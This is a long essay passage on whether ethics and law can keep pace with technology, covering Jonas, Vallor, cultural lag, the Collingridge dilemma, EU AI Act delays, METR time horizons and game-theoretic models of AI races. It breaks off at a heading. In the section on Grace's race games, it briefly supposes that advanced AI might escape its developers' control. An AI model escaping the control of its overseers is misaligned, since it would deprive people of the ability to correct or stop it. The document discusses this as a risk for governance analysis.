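Jonas's argument for a duty to the future rests on a theory of nature that many philosophers reject. He held that living things have purposes, that having purposes is better than having none, and that nature therefore contains value. Because only humans can take responsibility for this value, he argued, they ought to go on existing. Critics answer that facts about nature, such as that animals strive to live, do not by themselves imply that anyone ought to do anything. Jonas called this objection a dogma that assumes nature is value-free. But in an endnote that Dinneen quotes, he conceded that his starting point "exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives", so someone without that preference has no reason to accept the rest of his argument.

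Jonas's most persuasive example was a newborn baby. *Technology Serving Humanity* (Ryan, 2018) recounts his view that the baby's mere breathing obliges everyone nearby to take care of it, without expecting anything in return. The example shows that a duty need not be a bargain. It gives less support for a duty to ensure that humanity has a future, because the baby already exists, and a duty to feed a child does not imply a duty to have children.

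The best defence of Jonas is that most of the restraint he calls for doesn't depend on his theory of purpose in nature. Suppose a company buries poison in drums that will leak in 200 years. People will almost certainly be living nearby, and whoever they are, they will have an interest in clean water. Scanlon's contractualism, which ruled out the secret pesticide test upstream from a town, probably rules this out too. A catastrophe that ended humanity would also kill everyone then alive, which is reason enough to forbid it. Jonas's theory is needed only for cases in which humanity would end without any living person being wronged, for example if everyone freely decided to have no children, and few decisions about technology are like that.

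### Could a democracy show such restraint?

Jonas doubted that elected governments could do what he asked, because they answer to present voters and, in his words, "the non-existent has no lobby". By the time future people can complain, those responsible will be dead. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he therefore considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might be needed to impose sacrifices, and might even have to deceive the public, as Plato had suggested with his "noble lie".

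*Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* (2021) concludes that Jonas's ethics is incompatible with liberal democracy, and that a total technocratic government could dehumanise the people it was meant to protect. Dinneen reads Jonas's passages on tyranny as another use of the heuristics of fear, intended to make citizens change their habits voluntarily before a crisis left them no choice. This reading fits Jonas's method, but it does not show that citizens will respond, and a reader who is frightened enough may decide that tyranny is justified.

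A better reply to Jonas's doubt is that unelected governments have no lobby for the unborn either. The Soviet state planned decades ahead and answered to no voters, yet it diverted so much river water to cotton fields that most of the Aral Sea dried up. Democracies have sometimes given the future legal weight. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, and parliament then set stricter targets. Many of the people who sued were young, so the court could protect later generations through the rights of living citizens. That would be harder for a danger several centuries away. Grelz notes that Anders also objected to rule from above because he thought it would widen the gap by taking the decision away from people.

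### Changing people

If judgement cannot keep up with power, one remedy is to improve the people who judge. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the American philosopher Shannon Vallor proposed doing this through moral education. She argued that nobody can foresee the social effects of new technologies well enough to write rules for all of them, so people need the character to cope with surprises. She took from Aristotle, Confucius and Buddhism the idea that people acquire virtues by practice, and listed twelve that a technological society needs, including honesty, self-control, humility and care. A family that uses a robot to nurse an ailing parent, for instance, may get good nursing but lose the chance to learn how to care for someone. Vallor would have the family consider that loss before buying the robot.

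The main objection is that character forms slowly and may give way under the pressures that fast technology creates. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson tested theology students by sending them across a campus, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those told to hurry. The study suggests that even an engineer with a good character needs a reasonable deadline, though it was small and doesn't prove that virtue is an illusion. Vallor could accept this, since she wanted institutions to support good habits, but then much of the responsibility for good conduct falls to whoever sets the deadlines.

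Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu thought education was too slow to be enough. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argued that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they respond weakly to large numbers of victims, much as Anders had said. But technology has made it easier for a few people to kill very many. To supplement ordinary moral teaching, Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted scientists to look for drugs or genetic treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

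The philosopher John Harris replied that people who could not choose evil would have no virtue in choosing good. This is a strong objection to a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible, but Persson and Savulescu could answer that a naturally kind person is no less free than a cruel one. It is harder for them to explain who would run the programme. The officials who chose the treatment and decided whether to make it compulsory would have the same unimproved morals as everyone else, as Persson and Savulescu acknowledged. No suitable drug exists either. Oxytocin, a hormone that once looked promising, made Dutch men favour their own group in experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011). Jonas had already objected in his essay that treating behaviour directly turns responsible people into "programmed behavior systems", which he thought would destroy part of what restraint was meant to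 protect.

Vallor's proposal is the safer of the two, and it suits technologies that many people shape together, because each better decision does some good. Neither proposal offers much protection against a weapon that one person could use alone. Suppose one person in a million would be willing to release an engineered plague. That would be 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, and a treatment or an education that reformed 99% of them would still leave 80. The number of people who can get such a weapon therefore matters more than how good most of them are.

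## Can ethics and law keep up with fast change?

Even people of good character need time to learn what a new technology does and agree on what is right, and governments need more time to turn that agreement into enforceable rules. Britain's first mobile phone networks opened in 1985. Twelve years later, in 1997, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani reported from Toronto that drivers were about four times as likely to crash while using a phone, and that hands-free sets seemed no safer. Britain took about six more years to ban hand-held phones at the wheel, in December 2003, and it still allows hands-free calls after almost thirty years of evidence.

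Each of these delays needs a different remedy. More research would not settle the dispute about hands-free calls, and a quicker parliament would not have helped in 1990, when hardly anyone had studied the danger. Writers who complain that ethics cannot keep up with technology often don't say which delay they mean.

### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn gave the complaint its classic form in 1922. He separated material culture, such as tools and factories, from the laws, customs and institutions by which people adjust to it. He thought that most changes now began in material culture and that the adjustment came late, a delay he called *cultural lag*. His main example was industrial accidents. Under the old American rules, an injured worker had to prove that his employer was negligent, and usually got nothing if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Those rules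 may have suited a small workshop, but they were a poor fit for a steel mill. Factory machines were already injuring many people by about 1870, yet lasting state compensation laws began only in 1911. Ogburn expected such lags to pile up as inventions came faster, perhaps until people cleared them away all at once in a revolution.

Critics have attacked the idea ever since. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that it stayed popular for so long because it let scholars take sides on social issues while appearing to measure them. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis as unsound, partly because it presumes that the parts of a culture belong together and that norms progress. Calling the years between a machine and a law a lag also requires a judgment that the law was needed. A mill owner in 1890 might have disagreed because the old rules suited his factory.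 The word "lag" also suggests that the law should catch up with the machine, though one could equally argue that the machine's introduction should have been delayed.

Even if Ogburn was right, his examples don't show that ethics must fail. *Social Change*, Floyd Allport's 1924 review of Ogburn's book, describes how industry upset family life until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws met the new needs. These reforms came too late for those who had already spent their childhood in a mill, but they governed what factories did afterwards.

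### The Collingridge dilemma and the policy vacuum

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained the problem with waiting to control a technology. Early on, when people can control it, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In 1905 a city could have kept cars out with a few signs, but its council had no way to foresee smog and distant suburbs. Fifty years later the council knew about both, but a ban would have been much harder because residents had bought houses they could reach only by car.

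In the *Collingridge dilemma*, people are slow to learn a technology's effects, as Jonas had also stressed, and acting on what they learn becomes harder over time. The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that managing risk has been harder where scientists have only just identified how the harm arises, where the harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, and where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined.

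Knowing the facts may not be enough either. In 1985 the American philosopher James Moor argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* that computers give people new choices for which they have no policy, or only an inadequate one. He called this a *policy vacuum* and thought a conceptual vacuum often lay behind it. A legislature that wants to protect computer programs, for example, must decide whether a program is an idea that nobody can own, a text that can be copyrighted or a process that can be patented. Until it does, a judge can't tell whether two programs are the same. But Moor added that existing rules already cover many wrongs involving computers. Stealing a computer from an office is theft under rules far older than computers, so much of ethics applies to a new technology from the start.

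The *pacing problem* is the claim that law and ethics are falling further behind technology. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected the case for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under none. In 2001, the appeal judges in the American competition case against Microsoft had to rule on conduct that was six years old, and remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

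The philosopher Peter French extends the charge to ethics in his foreword to the book. He argues that utilitarians, who want the greatest happiness for the greatest number, cannot add up effects they don't know, and that Kantians cannot tell whether a new technology will use people merely as means. He is right about the utilitarians. But a company that secretly tests a product on its customers treats them as mere means whatever the result, so Kantians can often judge without predicting effects. Andrew Askland argues more carefully in his introduction that ethics can sink into "empty platitudes" when people don't know the relevant facts. On that account, ethics is slow mainly because it takes time to learn those facts.

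### Why deliberation is slow

Better organisation could cure some of the slowness of democratic government. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2017) distinguishes this from the slowness that is part of democracy's design, and cites Aristotle's view that deliberation is slow by nature. If 400 members of a parliament speak for ten minutes each, the debate takes about 67 hours, and no computer can shorten it unless some members give up their turn to speak. People who would lose from a bill need time to find that out and make themselves heard, and members then need time to change their minds.

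When governments hurry, power shifts to the executive. The American political theorist William Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), argues that the executive was meant to act quickly and legislatures and courts to be more deliberate, so high speed upsets the balance between them. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* describes the result as government by fiat, with parliaments and courts pushed aside because they take time. The United States Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some members complained that they had not been able to read it. In 2015 Congress ended the mass collection of phone records that officials had justified under the act. A legislature can act quickly, but it may do so without working out an agreement and have to return to that work later.

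In *Social Acceleration*, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life drive one another in a loop. The philosopher David Oderberg (2026), in *AI-era philosophy must rediscover the lost art of taking our time*, gives the example of email, which saved time for a while, until people sent more emails. If all of society works like this, a parliament that speeds up will soon be behind again. But van Kersbergen, in *SLOMODEMO*, notes that the theory of social acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision, so governments can't use it to predict how far behind they will fall, or in which fields.

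Saward, in *Slow Democracy*, treats time as something people can design into institutions. Britain has done this with new drugs. Since 2011 ministers have been able to ban a substance quickly for up to a year, which gives scientific advisers time to study it before a decision is made about a permanent ban.

### Sixteen months in Europe

The European Union's AI Act shows how the delays combine. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Providers of these systems would have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. But in July 2026 the Union postponed the first of these duties to 2 December 2027, as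 the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Companies had lobbied for more time, and the technical standards they needed in order to comply were late. Lawmakers had already agreed on the duties, so most of the 16-month postponement is an example of the last delay, between agreement and enforcement.

How far AI might advance in that time depends on the measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI company Anthropic said that this horizon was doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At four months per doubling, the horizon would double four times in sixteen months.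 If the trend held, models with a one-hour horizon when the duties were first due would have successors with a 16-hour horizon when the duties applied.

The factor of 16 is uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Over the 487 days of the postponement, the shorter doubling time gives a factor of about 44 and the longer one less than 6. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are not suited to them, and its best estimates have already reached 16 hours.

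Even a precise figure would not measure harm, because a program can wrongly reject a job application in a second, while a system that spends two days on a company's accounts may hurt nobody. The harm from postponing rules for hiring software depends on how many people apply through it in those 16 months and how often it treats them unfairly, and task length measures neither. The doubling time is more relevant to dangers that require long, unsupervised work, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network.

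### Amodei and Littlejohn

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse before an army fells his forest. He wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could grow from an amusing toy into a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He conceded that lawmakers are often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers. His forecast assumes that AI keeps improving with more computing power, and his company sells the technology he is making predictions about. But even if AI improves much less than he expects, it could still change faster than Congress can legislate.

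Amodei used the Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first backed only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody could say what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Laws like the one California passed in 2025 made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which would give later lawmakers evidence. By June 2026 he thought that evidence existed, citing the cybersecurity threat from Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview. He wanted rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory tests and a power to block or reverse a model's release.

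This sequence is a sensible answer to the ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma, since disclosure places little burden on companies and speeds up learning. But governments may not be able to act on what they learn. The speed of AI partly helps them. A badly placed dam may stand for a century, but companies replace their AI models every few months, so a regulator who missed one model can examine the next. Reversing a release is harder. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with a copy can keep using it.

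Brad Littlejohn, of the conservative think tank American Compass, thought governments should not wait for evidence of harm. A government adviser had told him that the conservative policy was to let AI spread and then legislate against particular harms as they appeared. Littlejohn replied in late 2026 that this treats society as software and its troubles as bugs to patch. He drew on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, who held that things are easier to break than to restore, so innovators must prove their case. He found the same rule in Richard Hooker, an Elizabethan theologian, who told church reformers that, as the plaintiffs, they bore the burden of proof.

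Littlejohn's rule requires makers to prove a technology safe before people use it. Regulators already apply this rule to new medicines, but a drug trial has a stated purpose and lasts a limited time. To learn what artificial companions do to friendship over twenty years, researchers would have to let people live with them that long. If only use can prove safety, the rule amounts to a ban, which Littlejohn did not want. He thought that anyone who merely shouted "stop" would be run over. His rule works better for limited trials. A school authority could require evidence from a few volunteer classes before allowing an AI tutor everywhere, and could end the trial if the pupils did badly.

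### Does lag mean failure?

A late law is a failure only if nothing else constrains people in the meantime, and general principles often do. In 1932 Britain's highest court decided the case of a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. It held that manufacturers owe a duty of care to the people who use their products. Judges have since applied this principle to goods that did not exist in 1932, without waiting for Parliament. Detailed rules go out of date faster. In 1958 the United States banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, when lawmakers believed such substances were rare. Later research suggested that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Courts would not let officials ignore trivial risks, and Congress did not relax the rule until 1996, and then only for pesticide residues.

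Principles have a drawback too, because they are vague, and a manufacturer may learn what "care" requires only after someone has been hurt and a court has ruled. Codes of conduct and industry standards can be more specific, and organisations can revise them without a legislature. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, recommends this "soft law" for AI, though he calls it perhaps "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". It shortens the last delay by giving up legal enforcement, so it does little to restrain a company that sees an advantage in ignoring it.

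Lawmakers can also agree in advance on a rule that applies once a threshold is crossed, which lets them do the slow work before the danger arrives. But they also have to decide early how to measure the threshold. In 1990 Congress set graduated duties for areas with too much ozone in the air, based on a limit of 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same legislation required regulators to review the limit every five years. In 1997 they changed both its level and the way they measured it, so the graduated duties no longer fitted the limit, and years of lawsuits followed. A law triggered by the length of tasks AI can complete would face the same trouble, because METR's tests already work less well at the top of their range.

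Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge advised keeping several technological options open and preferring those with a low *control cost*, the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Suppose a power company can build one large plant or twenty small ones for the same money. If it builds the small plants one at a time and the third reveals a serious fault, it has spent 15% of its budget and can change course, though it may lose some economies of scale by building small.

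Collingridge also warned of a *hedging circle*. Planners who fear an electricity shortage forecast high demand and build for it, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and the forecast seems to have been right. He thought people should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps. That is good advice about power stations, but it would forbid releasing a self-spreading organism. Forbidding it may be right, but the restraint would then come from a prohibition and not from learning by trial. Collingridge did not explain who counts as affected by such a decision or how they would get a say in it. A company under pressure from competitors also may not want to keep its options open.

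### When the standard changes too

All these remedies assume that people know what they want to protect, but a technology can change that too. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues call this *technomoral change*. The contraceptive pill, for example, removed one of the main reasons people had given against sex outside marriage, and many stopped thinking it wrong. In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (2009), Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink considered how an obesity pill might change people's views about who is responsible for their weight. Moor had noticed something similar in the American election of 1984, when television networks used computers to announce the winner while people in over half the states were still voting. People had been asking how efficiently computers could count votes, but now they had to ask whether an election was fair if some people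 knew the result before they voted.

This makes lag harder to measure, because the gap can close either when legislators restrain the technology or when people stop minding what it does. Askland, introducing the book by Marchant and colleagues, recalls that Scott McNealy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, told people that they had no privacy and should "get over it". If everyone took his advice, the law would no longer seem behind, even though nobody had governed the technology.

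People can have good reasons for changing their norms in response to a technology. Many who accept the pill can give reasons, such as a woman's interest in deciding when to have children, that would have made sense before the pill existed. Whether the reasons would have made sense beforehand is a fair test of a new norm, and someone who accepts surveillance only because she has stopped noticing it fails that test. The test is imperfect because people who judge the reasons afterwards have grown up with the technology. But people asked before a technology arrives may cling to norms that they would gladly drop after some experience. It helps to ask them at both times, which is possible only if the technology spreads slowly enough for someone to remember life without it.

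### Slowing the technology

Governments can also slow the technology instead of trying to speed up ethics. Littlejohn quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that slowing a trend can be useful even if the trend eventually prevails. Polanyi was writing about the enclosure of common land in England, which Tudor and early Stuart governments resisted for over a century but did not stop. He argued that the delay gave country people time to find other work, and that we may be able to control the pace of a change even when we can't control its direction. Historians doubt that the laws against enclosure had much effect, so the case illustrates his argument but is weak evidence for it. Still, the argument is sound. If 10,000 families lose their living and other trades can take in 500 a year, losses spread evenly over twenty years leave no family without work, while losses in a single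 year leave 9,500 families without it.

How much slowing is enough depends on whether it has to allow time for testing or for legislation. In November 2026 Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Testers can learn a good deal about a model in 90 days, but a legislature could hardly begin to debate their findings, so the rules for acting on a bad result would have to be in force before the wait began.

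## Can anyone hold back when rivals do not?

A company that waited 90 days before using a new model to build the next one would give its rivals 90 days to catch up. Its directors might therefore refuse to wait even if they accepted every argument for waiting. Ethics can fail even when people know the danger and agree on what is right, because each would lose too much by acting alone.

### Two rivals

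Suppose two rival companies or countries each choose between racing to build a dangerous technology and holding back. If both hold back, each gets an outcome worth 3. If both race, each gets 2, because neither gains a lead and both run the risk. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. The numbers are invented and cover everything the rivals care about, including money and safety.

Each rival does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

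In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling found a similar problem in ice hockey. Most professionals played without helmets although they knew the danger. One player said he didn't wear one because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all do it. The National Hockey League began requiring new players to wear helmets in 1979.

A penalty for racing can change a rival's choice. Suppose it lowers the racer's payoff by 1.5, whether through a fine, lost customers or the racer's own shame. The table shows what one rival gets without a penalty, with a penalty on every racer, and with a penalty only on a rival that races alone.

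| One rival's choice | The other's choice | No penalty | Penalty on every racer | Penalty on a lone racer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hold back | Race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Any penalty above 1 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, provided that every racer pays it. If the penalty is a fine of 1.5 and inspectors catch only some racers, they must catch more than two-thirds of them for the expected fine to exceed 1.

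Many norms bind people only as long as others keep them. A country may be ashamed to be the first to build a forbidden weapon but not to be the second. If shame lowers the payoff only for a rival that races alone, the same two rivals could settle into either both holding back or both racing. Both outcomes are stable because a rival that starts racing while the other holds back sees its payoff fall from 3 to 2.5, and one that stops while the other races sees its payoff fall from 2 to 1.

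Which one they reach depends on trust. If a rival thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 1 + 2*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + 0.5*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60% will therefore race, even if both governments would much prefer mutual restraint.

Conscience on one side does not restrain the other. If only one rival would feel shame at racing, it holds back and gets a payoff of 1, while the other races and gets 4. Severino expected groups in the first rival's position to set their values aside.

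Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can enforce restraint themselves. Suppose each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Even without a penalty, a rival that breaks the truce gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so it does at least as well by keeping the truce if the chance of another round is always at least a half. But this doesn't work if the first win ends the contest.

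### When cutting corners wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race of this final kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had AI in mind but thought the model could fit other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever develops them first.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

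The maximum *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. If *μ* is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, even itself. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

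If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*. But in one case out of *n* the team would have won anyway, and in that case it adds *ε* to its risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. This probability rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

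They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

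Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can react to it. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have nothing to react to, but a team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

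There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

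These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow development, though a company whose product keeps failing may also lose time and customers. It also leaves out bargaining, which Armstrong and colleagues recommended in practice, suggesting that teams build trust, merge or agree to abandon the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

### Does competition choose for us?

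If rivals can force one another to race, they may also force one another to adopt any technology that gives an advantage. Ellul thought technique grew by itself, but Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, thinks rivalry drives much of this growth. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he responded to the old argument that technology merely opens a door by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". If one group adopts something that makes it stronger, the others must eventually follow or lose their resources to that group.

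Dafoe uses farming as one example. The evidence suggests that it made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years, yet it spread. On his account, it could have spread even if most people didn't prefer it, because farmers could feed more fighters from the same land than neighbouring foragers could.

He calls his theory *military–economic adaptationism*, and he accepts that competition does not determine everything. Historians who study inventions closely and theorists who study large trends may both be right, he says, at different scales. For example, cyclists and manufacturers can decide what a bicycle looks like, while competition determines whether armies keep their horses. He warned people who want to change history that the system will in some places resist their efforts with equal force, and advised them to work where they can have a lasting effect. This supports the conditional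 claim, since it implies that moral objections have more effect where competition is weaker.

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, go further. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They point out that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Separate civilisations also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army.

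They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power, one of the usual counterexamples, because coal and gas do much the same job. The real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built. They say a single generation of restraint on human cloning, which looks like a better counterexample, proves little because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an important advantage.

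Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor's refusal is rarely enough to stop a technology. It doesn't show that an agreement would fail, because Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium and nobody had asked them to give it up. Examples of simultaneous invention also leave out inventions that people could have made and did not. Katja Grace noted in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that Alexander Fleming saw a mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Demand was enormous, since bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930.

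Civilisations also converge only partly. The Aztecs' world had small wheeled figurines but no carts. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects such differences among premodern societies, argues that technology could take more paths than people assume. But it also considers the objection that these cases may reveal little about the modern era.

The claim about AI also narrows during the Mechanize essay, from the whole course of civilisation to technologies that give "quick, overwhelming" advantages. Even for these, Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay or regulate the technology, and deny only that anyone can prevent it. They also have a commercial interest in being right, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. That interest is a reason to check their examples, though it does not refute them.

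The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the determinists treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. Societies have become better at acting together before, and could do so again. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argued that people can at least choose which technologies to develop first, for example by developing defences before dangerous capabilities. Neither reply shows that rivals will cooperate, but the determinists need to show that cooperation is impossible.

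### A prize that may destroy the winner

Competition favours a technology only if it benefits the people who adopt it. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that very advanced AI may not benefit its adopters, because it might escape their control. She compared three simple games, starting with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes the other's possessions, worth 10, for a net gain of 9. If both build, each loses 1. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does.

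In the second game, building destroys everything, so each player loses 10 and any builder loses another 1. Neither player has a reason to build, even if the rival does. The third game is halfway between the first two, with a 50% chance of destruction, and each player does best to copy the rival. A lone builder can expect to lose 1, the average of gaining 9 and losing 11. If both build, each can expect to lose 6, but a player who holds back while the other builds can expect to lose 10.

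Her games extend to any chance of destruction *d*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*d*, so it beats mutual restraint only if *d* is below 45%. Joining a rival who is already building is worth −1 − 10*d*, which is better than the −10 for holding back if *d* is below 90%. Below 45%, the game is an ordinary arms race. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other, and above 90% each does best by not building.

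Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers, and her results depend heavily on one of them, which treats the destruction of everything as no worse than losing one's possessions to a rival. If destruction costs each player 100 instead, building alone is worth 9 − 110*d*, and it pays only if *d* is below about 8%. But the threshold for joining a rival stays at 90%, because that player faces the same catastrophe whether or not it builds. A terrible risk is therefore a much stronger reason not to start a race than to drop out of one alone. This changes if a second builder adds to the danger, as extra teams usually do in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

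Grace also built a model in which one side's safety work partly protects the other side. In one example, AI built without enough safety has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of what the first side learns about safety also helps the rival. The first side does best by working only on safety, though it then has no chance of winning the race. This result depends on the rival using the safety work it receives, and Grace acknowledged that small changes in such assumptions could reverse the advice.

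The companies are plainly racing, but Grace (2026) argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this does not show racing is good for them. She imagined cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies could, without knowing whether the horses held treasure or soldiers. A city would be foolish to hurry just because its neighbours did. In a 2023 article for TIME, she wrote that researchers and investors might gain fame and money from a race that was bad for nearly everyone else.

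Her argument works only on people who share her view of the danger. A developer who puts the chance of destruction at 2% will race in any version of the game above. If ten developers make separate estimates and nine decide that the risk is too high, the tenth can still build, so the most optimistic one decides for all of them. More evidence about the danger could help, since these developers already agree that destroying the world would be wrong. But only a penalty or a physical obstacle would stop someone who knows the risk and accepts it for private gain.

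### Checking what a rival does

In October 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint described a common objection to pausing AI training, that the United States and China fear falling behind each other too much to sustain a pause. In the two-player example, this fear lowers each side's estimate that the other will hold back. Verification can raise that estimate even if the two sides do not like each other. If inspections raise it from 50% to 80%, and the 1.5 penalty applies to a lone racer, holding back becomes the better choice, worth 2.6 compared with 2.4 for racing.

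How well this works depends on what inspectors can see. UDN's *AI減速豈可球員兼裁判* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper column, describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a company that slows down first may lose investors and staff without making the world safer. It argues that governments can't see algorithms but can track advanced chips, their specialised packaging and the energy used in data centres, because these are physical. A government would have trouble hiding a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Still, counting chips doesn't reveal what people run on them, and better methods may let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

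Inspectors also have to find a violation early. If a secret project takes a year, the other side has nine months to respond when inspectors discover it after three months, but only one month when they discover it after eleven. A country that expects so little warning may race from the start as a precaution.

Inspections could also reveal how far ahead a laboratory is, and a leader who learns that a rival is close may cut back on safety. Armstrong and his co-authors found this danger in shared information, but they also recognised that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder to build trust and reach an agreement. Inspectors could reduce both problems by reporting only whether each side had stayed within the agreed limit.

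Rivals should also find it easier to agree if they can keep most of what they were racing for. In a podcast recorded in July 2026 and introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, the guest proposed slowing AI down, but even under this plan only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Both countries would get extraordinarily powerful machines, only later.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

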